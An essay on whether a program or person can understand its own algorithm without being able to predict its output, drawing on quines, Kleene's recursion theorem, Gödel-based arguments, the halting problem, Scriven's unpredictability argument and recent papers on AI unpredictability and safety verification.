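# Whether understanding one's own algorithm requires the ability to predict it

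## The question, the terms and the argument to be tested

A computer program can contain its own full source code and still be unable to state its result before computing it. Could such a program, or a person in a similar position, still understand itself? The question touches computability theory, the philosophy of science, the philosophy of action and psychology, and researchers now put versions of it to language models. Much of the difficulty lies in distinguishing between having a description of oneself, predicting oneself and understanding oneself. A common argument conflates these when it answers no, on the ground that anything unable to predict its own behaviour does not understand itself.

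A brief version of the disagreement appears in the comments on *Two straw men fighting*, an August 2010 post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. The discussion began with a claim about free will, that people have to go through the whole process of making a decision before they know its outcome. Someone then asked about an AI that knew its own source code (the text of a program as programmers write it). One commenter wrote that no AI can predict its decisions in detail before making them, because it has to run the code to find out what the code returns. Another replied that prediction can be useful without being perfect, and that a system that cannot predict everything can still examine and improve its parts. For example, an AI with a module that factors whole numbers by brute force, trying one candidate after another, could read the module, see that it is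 slow and replace it with the number field sieve, the fastest known general method for very large numbers. It could do this without knowing what the old module would have returned for any particular number.

Both seem partly right, but the first claim is too strong as it stands. Someone else in the thread described a toy AI with a very short top-level rule, which tells it to self-destruct under water and to use a complicated, partly random decision function anywhere else. As long as the AI does not rewrite itself, it can learn from the rule alone what it will do under water, but almost nothing about what it will do on dry land. The first commenter agreed that an AI can predict some aspects of its behaviour, but would not count self-destructing under water as an intelligent decision, and compared the prediction to a person knowing they will die if their brain is crushed. The commenter also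 made a separate claim, that a decision has to feel open to whoever is making it. The other side replied that designers might well want rules of this kind. An agent that can prove from its own code that it will keep a promise may bargain better than one that cannot.

Another example from the thread is harder to dismiss. A program has to choose between cooperating and defecting, the two moves in the prisoner's dilemma. It first analyses its own code, then runs two nested loops that only count up to about the largest whole number the machine can store, and then defects if the counter is above 2. The counter always ends far above 2, so the program always defects. On a machine with 64-bit integers, the loops take roughly 3 × 10³⁸ passes, or some 10²² years at a billion passes a second. The proof that the program will defect takes a few lines, and optimising compilers routinely make the same sort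 of inference when they delete an empty loop. The program could therefore work out its decision from its source code long before reaching it. The commenter who wrote the program more or less admitted that it is silly, but it is still relevant because the claim was about what an agent can and cannot do with its own source code.

### A program that looks for a factor

The factoring module makes a better example than either of these, because it does real work and its output is not obvious. Take a program that finds the smallest factor of 8051, leaving aside 1, by dividing by 2, 3, 4 and so on until a division leaves no remainder. Suppose also that 8051 is known not to be prime. (There are quick tests that establish this without turning up a factor.)

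Anyone who has read the program can say a good deal about the run before it starts. The answer will be prime, because if it were a product of smaller numbers, each of those would also divide 8051, and the program would have stopped at one of them earlier. The answer will also be at most 89, because factors come in pairs that multiply to 8051, and two numbers above its square root, about 89.7, would have too large a product. There are 88 candidates from 2 to 89, so the program needs at most 88 divisions. Some of these are unnecessary, because once 2 has failed, every other even number must fail too. A version that skips them needs at most 45 divisions.

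A reader can prove the program correct, set an upper limit on its running time and rewrite it to run faster without knowing that its answer is 83. The program finds 83 at the 82nd division, or at the 42nd if it skips the even numbers.

### Terms

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step procedure that determines how inputs turn into outputs. A *program* is one way of writing an algorithm down, so the same algorithm for finding a factor can be written in many programming languages. The *output* is whatever a run produces, such as a number in the factor search, or a move in a game or a sentence in other systems. Some algorithms draw random numbers, as the toy AI does on dry land. It is simplest to count those draws as inputs, because otherwise there is no single output to predict, and the failure to predict one has nothing to do with self-knowledge.

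The factoring program could also be part of a larger system that can read it and comment on it. A *self-description* is a system's internal representation of its own program, and it is complete if it leaves nothing out. Complete self-descriptions are possible, since some programs print their own full text, but they may not be very useful by themselves. Another LessWrong commenter, objecting to self-printing programs as a model of self-knowledge, argued that someone with a printout of the exact state of every neuron in their brain would still have to analyse it at a higher level of abstraction to learn anything useful from it.

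*Exact self-prediction* means correctly stating one's own specific output before the process that produces it has finished. A system would do this if it announced "83" while still testing divisors in the forties. *Partial self-prediction* means correctly stating, in advance, some property, range or probability of one's own output, such as "a prime no larger than 89". A *self-explanation* is a system's account of how it reached its own output, whether or not the account is true. A system that did 82 divisions and then reported that it had recognised 83 as a factor without calculating would have given a false self-explanation.

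*Self-understanding* means grasping how and why one's own algorithm produces its outputs. "Grasping" is deliberately vague because people disagree about which test would show it. If the definition included the ability to predict, it would settle the question without argument.

A distinction drawn by David Marr (1945–1980), a British cognitive scientist best known for his work on vision, helps with that vagueness. He separated three levels for describing a system that processes information: what it computes and why, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that runs the procedure. For the factoring program, the top level is finding the smallest factor above 1, the procedure is dividing by each candidate in turn, and the hardware could be a laptop or a person with a pencil.

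Different predictions about a program require knowledge at different levels. The output, 83, depends only on what the program computes, since every correct procedure for finding the smallest factor returns 83. The number of divisions, 82, depends on the procedure, and the running time depends on the hardware as well. So someone can predict the output exactly without performing the program's search or knowing whether it uses trial division or some other method. They might notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. Both of these are prime, so 83 is the smallest factor. The commenter who said that an AI must run its code to learn the result should perhaps have said that it must do some computation that determines the result. Often no computation shorter than running the code is known, so the difference hardly matters in practice, but it does matter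 to an argument about what is possible.

### The argument

The line of thought that leads from failed prediction to failed understanding has three steps.

1. To understand an algorithm is, at least, to be able to predict it.
2. No sufficiently capable system can predict itself.
3. So no such system can understand itself.

People do reason this way, though they seldom set out the steps. In a different LessWrong discussion, one commenter compared self-understanding to a bin containing itself and concluded that no system can understand itself, because the understanding would always escape it. Someone replied that he should not say "understanding" when he meant "containing a simulation". This reply bears on premise 1, because if a simulation gives exact predictions, the bin comparison convinces only someone who already thinks that understanding requires exact predictions.

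People do not understand their own brains very well, but this is weak evidence for the conclusion, because they do not understand the brains of chimpanzees or rabbits very well either, and for many of the same reasons. Evolution built all of these brains out of makeshift solutions, and living tissue is hard to probe. An agent whose designers had divided it cleanly into modules, with commented source code and labels on the parts that nobody had managed to analyse, would be in a far better position to study itself than people are. Whether it would still run into a limit depends on the argument's premises.

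Premise 2 can be true only if "sufficiently capable" picks out a class of systems without assuming the result. The first commenter in the 2010 exchange did not define such a class. The commenter said that any code transparent to the AI is not the code that makes its intelligent decisions, and that the decision algorithm as a whole could be transparent only to something more intelligent. Asked for a proof, the commenter answered that there could not be one, because intelligence has no mathematical definition. No example could then count against the premise, since any decision the AI predicted would no longer be classed as intelligent. A better argument is that a capable system already uses efficient methods, which leave few shortcuts for anyone trying to reach its answer first. As a system gets better at predicting things, it also becomes harder to predict, so it may never be able to predict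 its own decisions before it makes them. This is a plausible reason to expect self-prediction to be difficult, but it does not prove that it is impossible.

Premise 2 also needs an explanation of why prediction fails. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* gives a common one. It describes a question-answering AI that reasons about itself exactly as it reasons about anything else in the world. After inventing a cure for cancer, the AI reads newspaper stories about a famous AI that has done the same, and it tries to predict what such a machine would do. It may even read its own source code. The argument is that it cannot reason about itself perfectly, because it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and so on without end. This regress does arise for a system that has to copy every step of its own working, including the copying. But the program with the nested loops predicts its own choice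 by proving something about its code, which doesn't start a regress. The regress would establish premise 2 in full generality only if simulation were the only way to get an exact answer, and in some cases it is not. The mathematical results that come closest to premise 2 rule out only a method of prediction that is right in every case.

What premise 2 has to show depends on what "predict" means in premise 1, because the conclusion follows only if the word means the same in both. If it means exact prediction in advance, premise 1 implies that the person who wrote the factoring program does not understand it, because she cannot say beforehand that it will return 83 for 8051. Yet she can prove that it always stops, and she can explain why its answer must be prime, how to halve its work, and what would happen if the search began at 3 instead of 2 (given 8052, it would wrongly return 3). When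 83 appears on the screen, she learns a fact about 8051, and it is hard to believe that she comes to understand her program only then. Anyone who defends premise 1 in this sense has to say what was missing from her understanding of the algorithm.

A defender might loosen the requirement and count someone as able to predict an algorithm if they can work out its output, given enough time and paper. The programmer passes, since she can do 82 divisions by hand. But any system whose runs end can also predict itself in this sense, by running, so premise 2 is false of such systems.

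The remaining option is to require only partial prediction, such as some bounds on the output, some of its properties, or the effect of some changes to the program. Premise 1 then looks reasonable, because it would be odd to credit people with understanding a procedure if they could say nothing about what it would do. But Premise 2 would then mean that a capable system cannot predict even this much about itself. The toy AI foresees what it will do under water, and a system that can read its own factoring module can know before the search begins that the answer will be a prime no larger than 89. To rescue Premise 2, someone would have to show that a system loses this foresight as it becomes more capable, and nobody in the 2010 exchange gave a reason to think so.

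## Can a system contain a complete description of itself?

A computer program can contain a complete description of itself, despite a common objection that no system can. One version of the objection is that a full model of the system would be part of the system, so it would have to include a model of the model, then a model of that, and so on without end. Another is that a complete description would have to be as large as the system, yet also fit inside it along with everything else the system needs.

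### A program that prints itself

A *quine*, named after the philosopher W. V. Quine, is a program that prints its own full text without taking any input or opening the file that holds it. The obvious way to write one leads to a regress, because each attempt to print the missing text adds more text that must be printed. In Python, `print('hello')` prints the word hello, which is shorter than the program. Putting the whole program inside the quotation marks gives `print("print('hello')")`, but the output of this longer program still lacks the outer `print`.

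The solution is to store an incomplete text and use it twice. It works in English too:

> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction ends up writing the instruction itself. The Python version starts from a template of the whole program, with a gap where the quoted template should go. It then fills the gap with a quotation of the template and prints the result:

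```
t = 't = %r\nprint(t %% t)'
print(t % t)
```

The first line stores the template as `t`. Inside the template, `%r` marks the gap, `\n` stands for a line break, and `%%` produces a single percent sign. The second line puts a quoted copy of `t` into the gap and prints the result. The output begins with `t =` from the template, and the quoted template completes the first line. The line break and `print(t % t)` follow, so the output matches the original program character for character.

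There is no regress because the template contains a two-character mark in place of a copy of itself, and the copy that goes there contains the same mark. The size objection fails for a similar reason. The quoted template takes up 21 of the program's 39 characters, and the program uses those characters twice to write out its full text.

Part of the size objection is correct. A computer with *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, and it generally takes all *n* bits to specify which one. So no computer can always keep an exact copy of its entire current memory in one part of that memory. But this limit applies to recording the machine's current state. Its program can stay the same throughout a run and is usually much smaller than its memory.

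### Kleene's recursion theorem

Once a program has rebuilt its own text, it can do other things with it besides printing it. This one measures it:

```
t = 't = %r\ns = t %% t\nprint(len(s))'
s = t % t
print(len(s))
```

It prints 63, which is the number of characters in the program, counting the two line breaks.

The American logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that this works in general. Take any program P that expects a text and an input. Kleene's *recursion theorem* guarantees that there is a program *e* which, on every input *y*, does what P would do if its text were *e* itself. In symbols, *e*(*y*) = P(*e*, *y*). A programmer can therefore begin any program with "let *x* be my own text" and be sure that some program does exactly that. A system with a factoring module could obtain the module's text along with the rest of its own and print a faster version. (The theorem also allows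 a program to obtain a forecast of its own output and then do something else, which causes trouble for exact self-prediction.)

A system can have a true description of itself without knowing that it is true. The theorem guarantees that a correct self-description is possible, but the measuring program does not check whether its own is correct. If someone edits the program's last line so that it prints twice the length, but leaves the template alone, the program will rebuild and measure its old text and print 126. It will not detect that the template no longer matches its code.

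### Which machine am I?

Philosophers came to the question of knowing one's own program through an argument about whether the mind is a machine. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that if a consistent formal system includes enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms, there is some arithmetical truth it cannot prove. In his second theorem, he proved that such a system cannot prove its own consistency. The British philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people are not machines, because they can see that a statement is true even when a given machine cannot prove it.

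Paul Benacerraf answered in 1967 by setting out the assumptions the argument needs. Suppose that some program W produces everything I can prove. Suppose also that I have W's text, and can prove that W includes basic arithmetic and that I can prove everything it produces. Everyone in this debate idealises the mathematician as someone who proves only truths, so W is consistent, and I have just proved this. But W produces everything I can prove, so it proves its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent system can do that.

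So at least one of these assumptions is false. Lucas rejected the first and concluded that no such program exists. Benacerraf pointed out that I could equally well be a machine but unable to establish which one. If someone handed me my own program and told me it belonged to a stranger, I still could not prove all of those things about it.

*Gödel and the fundamental incompleteness of human self-knowledge* (Fano and Graziani, 2011) quotes a similar remark from a 1951 lecture, in which Gödel allowed that the mind, in pure mathematics, may be equivalent to a machine "unable to understand completely its own functioning". In context, his claim was about mathematical certainty rather than self-understanding in general. If a finite rule generates all the mathematics that people can recognise as true, they cannot know with mathematical certainty that everything it generates is correct. They can still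 check its results one at a time and come to trust it on that evidence.

Shapiro (2006), in *The Lucas-Penrose Thesis*, qualifies Benacerraf's conclusion in the same way: a person could not prove that they are a particular machine, but might have very good inductive evidence for it. This makes the conclusion much less alarming. People's knowledge of their own hearts and livers also rests on evidence rather than proof, and we don't conclude from this that they cannot understand these organs.

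### Knowing one's code or knowing one is right

Later work replaced the idealised mathematician with a precisely defined machine. Alexander (2011), in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*, imagines asking a machine to list everything it knows in the language of arithmetic plus a symbol K for "I know that". The machine *knows* a sentence if the sentence eventually appears on the list, whether or not the machine is conscious. The list must contain the logical truths, the standard axioms of arithmetic, whatever follows from sentences already on it, and statements that the machine's knowledge has these features. Everything on the list must also be true.

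Such a machine might also have either of two kinds of self-knowledge. It knows that it is truthful if, for every sentence, the list includes "if I know this sentence, then it is true". It knows its code if there is a particular program *e* such that, for every sentence, the list includes "I know this sentence exactly when program *e* lists it".

William Reinhardt proved in 1986 that no machine of this kind can know both its own code and that it is truthful, and Alexander gives a short version of the proof. Suppose a machine did know both. Gödel's methods yield an arithmetical sentence G that is true exactly when program *e* never lists G. If G were false, program *e* would list it, so the machine would know it, and it would be true. So G is true. The machine can follow this reasoning too, because every step relies on something it knows, so it knows G. But then program *e* lists G, which makes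 G false. The machine needs to know its code to turn a claim about its knowledge into a claim about arithmetic, and it needs to know that it is truthful to get from "I know G" to "G".

A machine can know that it is truthful or know its own program without knowing the other. Timothy Carlson showed in 2000 that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that *some* program lists everything it knows. It cannot tell which program, much as someone can know that one of the tickets in a raffle will win without knowing which. *A machine that knows its own code* (Alexander, 2013) constructs a machine that knows exactly which program generates its knowledge. Everything this machine knows is true, but it does not know that this is so.

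The construction uses Kleene's recursion theorem much as a quine does. Each number *n* is given a set of axioms that includes the claim "program *n* lists exactly what I know". Another program can list everything that follows from those axioms. By the recursion theorem, for some *n*, program *n* produces exactly that list, so the claim is true for this *n*. Carlson's machine was much harder to build. According to *The Rule of Global Necessitation* (2012), this is because his machines know their own truthfulness without restriction, so he had to analyze infinite ordinal numbers carefully.

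Alexander's machine can prove that 2 + 2 = 4 and that its program lists this, but it cannot prove that everything its program lists is true. Gödel's second theorem implies that it cannot even prove that its program will never list 0 = 1. Löb's theorem sets a related limit on how far a system can prove that its own proofs are sound. A machine can sometimes know both another machine's code and that the other machine is truthful. Alexander describes families of machines in which each one knows the exact code of every member, including itself, and knows that the members below it in a suitable ordering are truthful. The ordering prevents a contradiction like Reinhardt's, which would arise if two machines each knew the other's code and truthfulness.

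Wolfgang Schwarz objects that the whole Gödelian argument takes for granted that people can reason coherently about their own mathematical attitudes. He cites a formal version of the Knower Paradox, which involves a sentence such as "nobody knows this sentence". If somebody knew it, it would be true, and then nobody would know it. So nobody knows it. But this reasoning proves the sentence, so anyone who follows the proof seems to know it. Alexander's G works in nearly the same way. If Schwarz is right, the contradiction may come from ordinary assumptions about knowledge and tell us little about machines in particular.

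Even if we accept the trade-off as stated, it concerns proof and trust. Alexander's machine has a complete self-description and knows that it is accurate. This doesn't settle whether the machine understands its program, because "knows" here means only that the right sentences appear on a list.

### Agents that make mistakes

These machines never list a falsehood, but people make mistakes, and so does most useful software. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) criticises attempts to apply the results of Gödel and Turing to agents that make mistakes. In standard logic, every sentence follows from a single contradiction, so Gödel's theorem covers only systems without contradictions. Mathematicians do not meet this standard. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any flat map was widely accepted until Percy Heawood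 found a flaw in it in 1890.

Charlesworth also objects to arguments that treat "what humans can correctly prove" as a precise notion. An example is the sentence "No human can correctly prove that this sentence is true". If it were false, some human could correctly prove it, which would make it true. So it must be true. But a human who reasons this way seems to have correctly proved it, which would make it false.

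His own result, the *comprehensibility theorem*, first published in 2006, does not assume that agents are infallible. It deals with software that tries to solve halting problems, which involve determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. These include some hard mathematical questions. For example, a program of fewer than two dozen lines can search for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, and it took mathematicians over 350 years to show that this search never stops.

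The theorem is that if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about such a piece of software, it can also correctly deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems. For every program given to the software, the agent must be able to prove whether the software answers wrongly. It must also be able to prove what the answer is, wherever a proof exists. The agent has to be right about this software, but it can be wrong about everything else. The proof constructs a program that the software either misjudges or never gives a verdict on. An agent that can prove which of these happens can then determine for itself whether the program halts.

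If the software reproduced the agent's own abilities, the agent could deduce that it lacked an ability it has. So no agent can deduce all of these facts about a program equivalent to itself. Charlesworth connects this with the ancient Greek instruction "know thyself", but this requires another premise, which he calls Knuth's Thesis after the computer scientist Donald Knuth. According to the thesis, fully understanding a physical phenomenon requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth does not say whether he accepts the thesis, and he limits the result to "deductive self-comprehensibility".

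The theorem is less about understanding than its name suggests. The 2006 version used the word "understand", which Charlesworth replaced with "correctly deduce" for clarity. The agent has to deduce the software's outputs, so the theorem implies a limit on self-understanding if understanding an algorithm includes deducing its outputs, but it gives no reason to think that it does.

### The regress again

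Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, survey results of this kind and add a short proof of their own, which they call a sketch. They define being aware of a process as observing it and modelling it predictively. They argue that no process can be aware of itself, because the awareness would be part of the process. The process would then have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on forever, which would take infinite resources. They conclude that every agent is unaware of some of its internal processes.

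Quines show that this form of argument is not valid in general. If we replace "is aware of" with "has a complete description of", the reasoning is the same: the description is part of the program, so it has to include a description of the description, and so on. Yet the two-line program at the start of this section has a complete description of itself. If the argument works for awareness, it must be because awareness involves more than description.

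Self-observation might create a regress. If a monitor has to log every step a system takes, including the logging itself, each entry requires at least one more step, which requires another entry, so the log never catches up. This regress is real because every level takes time. It also fits two of the survey's assumptions, that every process uses resources and that awareness can lag behind a process only by a limited time.

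But Brcic and Yampolskiy also say that the model involved in awareness is simpler than the process it models, and a simpler model can leave things out. A system's model of itself might include a description of how its monitor works. That description would cover the monitor, including when it records its own activity, without a second monitor to watch the first.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's conclusion about agents holds in some cases. If an agent has finitely many processes and no chain of awareness among them loops back to its start, there is at least one process that none of them is aware of, so the agent is unaware of it. When there are loops, the proof treats a connected group of processes as one larger process and applies the regress to it again, so the proof is only as strong as the regress. Descriptions can form loops, since there are pairs of programs that print each other's text. Brcic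 and Yampolskiy leave open whether awareness can also form loops.

### What a printout lacks

None of this answers the LessWrong commenter's objection that a quine, like a printout of every neuron in one's brain, still has to be analysed. The two-line quine prints every character of itself but not how many there are. The longer program can print that number only because it includes an instruction to count the characters.

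People are almost in the opposite position. Nobody has a complete description of their own brain, but people know quite a lot about their habits, beliefs and typical mistakes, and cognitive psychology has added to this knowledge without tracking individual neurons. A self-model that leaves out nearly everything can be more useful than a complete one if it keeps what matters for the question being asked.

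The factoring program's text includes an instruction to start at 2 and count upwards, but not the conclusion that the answer will therefore be prime. A system with this text has everything it needs to reach that conclusion, but it still has to do the reasoning. Likewise, the program and the number 8051 together determine the output, 83, but neither contains it, so the system has to work it out.

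## Why exact self-prediction fails in general

A system that has its own text can sometimes work out its output in advance, as the program with the nested loops does. But no method of doing this works for every program, for three separate reasons. People who write about the limits of AI often cite these reasons together, although they rest on different assumptions and rule out different things.

### A program that does the opposite

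Suppose someone has written a predictor. It takes the text of any program that outputs 0 or 1, and it always answers with one of those two numbers as its forecast. By Kleene's recursion theorem a program can obtain its own text, so the following program is possible:

```
def contrary():
    me = own_text()
    return 1 - predict(me)
```

Here `own_text` stands for the method that quines use, and `predict` for the full code of the predictor. The program returns 1 if the predictor's answer is 0, and 0 if the answer is 1, so the predictor is wrong either way. This is a *diagonal argument*, a proof that builds a case in which a proposed method's answer makes that answer wrong.

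Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, reach the same result without the recursion theorem. Their program takes a program's code number, uses the predictor to find what that program would do given its own number, and returns the opposite. When it receives its own number, it contradicts the prediction. They conclude that a predictor that is never wrong must run forever on this case. They also argue that free will is uncomputable and lies outside physics, but this doesn't follow from the construction, which is an ordinary program.

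The contrary program is guaranteed to defeat only the predictor inside it. If that predictor answers 0, the program returns 1, and a predictor that always answers 1 gets it right. The second predictor fails on its own contrary program. So every predictor gets some program wrong, but there is no single program that they all get wrong. The proof also depends on the program returning the opposite of the forecast. If the last line were `return predict(me)`, any answer would be correct.

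The contrary program contains the predictor, so its forecasts of itself are always wrong. Yet its last line is easy to understand, and someone who also understood the predictor would understand the whole program, including why the forecast fails.

### No general method

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof is another diagonal argument. If such a program existed, a second program could run it on the second program's own code, then loop forever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs forever", so the answer would be wrong.

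Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost any question about what programs compute. *Rice's theorem* covers every property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No program can tell, for every program, whether it has such a property. One example is returning 83 when given 8051. To see why no general test for this can exist, take any program M and write a new one that runs M, ignores the result, and then finds the smallest prime factor of its input. The new program returns 83 for 8051 if M stops, and returns nothing if M doesn't, so a general test for returning 83 would solve the halting problem. The theorem doesn't cover the length of a program's text or whether it stops within a thousand steps, and both are easy to check.

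These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but the answer for a particular program can still be provable, as it is for the factoring program, which returns 83. In an essay for Open Philanthropy's contest on AI risk, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of calculators. Engineers make reliable ones, even though no general method can tell whether a program will always behave like a calculator, because someone could write a program that does so only if some other program halts.

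The two authors use the example against a 2021 argument by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input is safe for people. In the proof, an AI runs an arbitrary program and harms people if that program halts, so a perfect safety test would solve the halting problem. But a test could still work for an AI whose harmful behaviour doesn't depend on arbitrary programs in this way.

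These theorems apply to a system predicting only itself if it can run any program it receives. The Python interpreter is a single program, but if it could predict for every input whether it would finish, it would solve the halting problem for all Python programs. It could still predict the result for many particular inputs.

The halting problem is solvable for a machine with a fixed amount of memory and no further input. A machine with *n* bits has only 2ⁿ states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. For real machines the obstacle is usually time, because this test could take about 40 trillion years for a machine with just 100 bits running at a billion steps a second.

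### No time to spare

Suppose a program takes 1,000 steps on inputs of a certain kind, and a routine inside it always has the right answer, with good grounds for it, by step 600. The program could return the answer then and skip the rest. So if every program needs at least 1,000 steps, there can be no such routine. A system might guess the answer early, such as 83 at the first division, but it would still have to rule out the smaller candidates.

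This argument doesn't apply to wasteful programs. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 100 one by one performs 99 additions, while the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives the same total, 5050, in three operations. A system that could read its own adding loop might recognise the pattern and use the formula to predict its own output exactly before the loop finished. Manuel Blum also proved in 1967 that some problems have no fastest program, because any program that solves them can be replaced by one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

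A related result, the *time hierarchy theorem*, applies to predictors that have to cover many programs. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that programs with more time can solve more problems. In the theorem's usual form, for well-behaved time limits *f* and *g*, if *f*(*n*) log *f*(*n*) becomes negligible beside *g*(*n*) as the input length *n* grows, then some problem can be solved in about *g*(*n*) steps but not in about *f*(*n*). For example, some problems can be solved in about *n*³ steps but not in about *n*².

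The proof uses a contrary program with a limit of *T* steps. Suppose a predictor could always determine, in a small fraction of *T* steps, what any program with that limit would return. The contrary program would then have time to run the predictor on itself and return the opposite, making the prediction wrong. A general predictor must therefore sometimes take nearly as long as the programs it predicts.

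Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this to "deciders", which answer yes or no to a decision problem. If a decider has a time limit, you can always predict its decision by running it up to the limit, but a general technique "has to sometimes take longer than the deciders themselves". *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes Lloyd's stronger conclusion that a decider cannot know her decision beforehand "without effectively simulating the entire decision-making process". The theorem doesn't support this for every decider, because it only rules out a general technique that is always quick. A decider who is about to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 and say whether the total is even can predict her answer sooner with the formula n(n+1)/2.

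### People who resist prediction

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that some human choices are unpredictable in principle, even if determinism is true. He began with self-defeating forecasts. For example, an insurance agent refuses to cover a driver for collisions because of his terrible record. The driver realises that the agent expects another accident, takes more care, and doesn't have one.

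The agent could avoid this by keeping the forecast secret, but Scriven described a case in which secrecy doesn't help. The chooser wants above all to do something other than what the predictor expects. She has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies before she chooses. If it implied that she would pick a certain option, she would discover this and pick another. So the predictor's information either implies something false or implies no specific choice. Giving the predictor more information doesn't help, because the chooser gets it too. Scriven compared this to Gödel's theorem, since strengthening a formal system makes new statements provable but always leaves others unprovable.

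A year later, Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, pointed out a hidden premise. The predictor's failure shows something about the chooser only if the predictor had everything the task required, including enough time to calculate. The chooser also needs enough time to repeat the predictor's calculation, but that calculation has to account for the chooser's own.

The chooser and the predictor can't both have enough steps if each needs at least one more than the other has. If the chooser has a million steps and the predictor has two million, the predictor may finish and be right, because the chooser runs out of time before discovering the forecast. If the numbers are reversed, the predictor doesn't finish and has to guess. For any chooser there may be a predictor with enough time, and for any predictor a chooser with enough time, even if there is no pair in which both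 have enough. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe such a pair exists.

They also considered a chooser who can postpone her choice for as long as she needs. If the predictor can do the same, neither ever finishes, because if one did, the other could too, and the pair would have enough time after all. The chooser would therefore have to be able to calculate forever, which they did not accept as possible even in principle. They granted that for every predictor, some chooser can defeat it. The contrary program shows the same thing for computers, and I can't see that Scriven's argument shows more.

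Scriven briefly discussed the case in which predictor and chooser are the same person. Here Lewis and Richardson's reply is less help, because an outside predictor who runs out of time can get a faster computer, but a system cannot have more time than itself. If it is determined to defeat its own forecasts, it can defeat any that it finishes with time to spare. Most people deciding what to have for dinner have no such ambition, though, and Scriven's proof doesn't apply to them. (Donald MacKay's argument about free choice concerns whether the chooser could be bound to believe a forecast, which is a different question.)

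Scriven did not think any of this prevented understanding. He wrote that "exact explanation of human and computer actions is perfectly possible in principle", leaving quantum effects aside. On his view, we might learn afterwards exactly what caused a contrary person's choice, even though nobody could have inferred the choice in advance.

### The sealed envelope

These obstacles don't prevent one agent from predicting another. Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, observes that Alice needs only slightly more computing power than Bob to predict him. The time hierarchy theorem can't be strengthened much, because for long enough inputs, a program that takes about *n*^2.0001 steps can simulate any program that takes *n*² steps.

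Alice mustn't tell Bob her prediction beforehand, since he might defy it, but she can seal it in an envelope for him to open afterwards. She could also send him a cryptographic commitment, a scrambled message that she can't change and he can't read until she gives him the key. Aaronson thinks that if her predictions were reliable, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if he had known them beforehand. He considers it an open question in physics whether anyone could collect enough information about a human brain to make such predictions. To predict a deterministic program, Alice can copy its text and input.

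Sealing the forecast could also work inside a single system. If one module makes the forecast and the module that chooses never reads it, the system can't use the forecast to choose something different. The forecasting module would still need a shortcut or faster hardware to finish before the other module chooses.

### From prediction to understanding

Roman Yampolskiy has built broader claims on results like these. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he offers a proof that even someone who knows a superintelligence's goals cannot precisely and consistently predict its specific actions. A superintelligence here means a system more intelligent than any person. He argues that anyone who could predict its decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as intelligent as the system, which contradicts the definition.

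Yampolskiy's proof equates being able to predict a decision with being intelligent enough to make it, regardless of the time and tools used. But a clerk of ordinary intelligence could eventually get the system's answers by carrying out its program by hand. The proof also doesn't apply to self-prediction, because no system is more intelligent than itself. Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility, so the paper's conclusion is only about prediction.

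Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that some decisions of advanced AI have no explanation that is both completely accurate and comprehensible. For example, a neural network might use a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant to decide whether to approve the loan. Listing every fact and every weight would tell people very little, while naming only the two most important facts would leave out the other 98, which also contributed.

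Yampolskiy supports this with the theorem that no compression method can shorten every possible string of symbols without losing information. An explanation, however, has to keep only what is relevant to the decision, as he says himself. When the factoring program returns 2 for 8052, the even last digit explains the output completely, and the other digits don't matter. Some decisions may well have no explanation this short. But even if the only complete explanation of an output were the full record of the run, someone could still understand the algorithm that produced it.

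Yampolskiy also compares decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and infers from Gödel's theorem that some decisions have no explanation. But every run that ends has a finite record of its steps, which proves that the program returned its output. At most, Gödel's theorem might make it impossible to prove that a decision was the best one. This is relevant to Yampolskiy because he considers an ideal explanation to be a proof that the decision was correct, but proving a decision correct is different from explaining how the system reached it.

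Yampolskiy moves from prediction to self-understanding by citing Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem. He thinks it reasonable to conclude that a system that doesn't comprehend itself could not explain itself. But the theorem limits only what a system can deduce about a program equivalent to itself, and Yampolskiy gives no argument that comprehending oneself requires such deductions.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's self-prediction argument starts from the premise that no intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty. They argue that a sufficiently intelligent system could predict some of those results if it had an algorithm that could tell whether it was safe, and conclude that no such algorithm exists. They accept that a system can often predict itself with high probability, as when a person is fairly sure of not having ice cream for dinner, so the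 argument applies only to proofs of safety.

They have no proof of the first premise from more basic principles and rely on its intuitive plausibility. They say that deliberation involves weighing reasons and that there is no way to get the result without weighing them. But a system with ten considerations to weigh could know that the first counts for 100 points in favour of acting and that none of the other nine can count for more than 10 against. It could then be certain of the result before looking at those nine. One could reply that it has already finished deliberating by then, but if every way of reaching the answer early counts as deliberation, the premise is true by definition.

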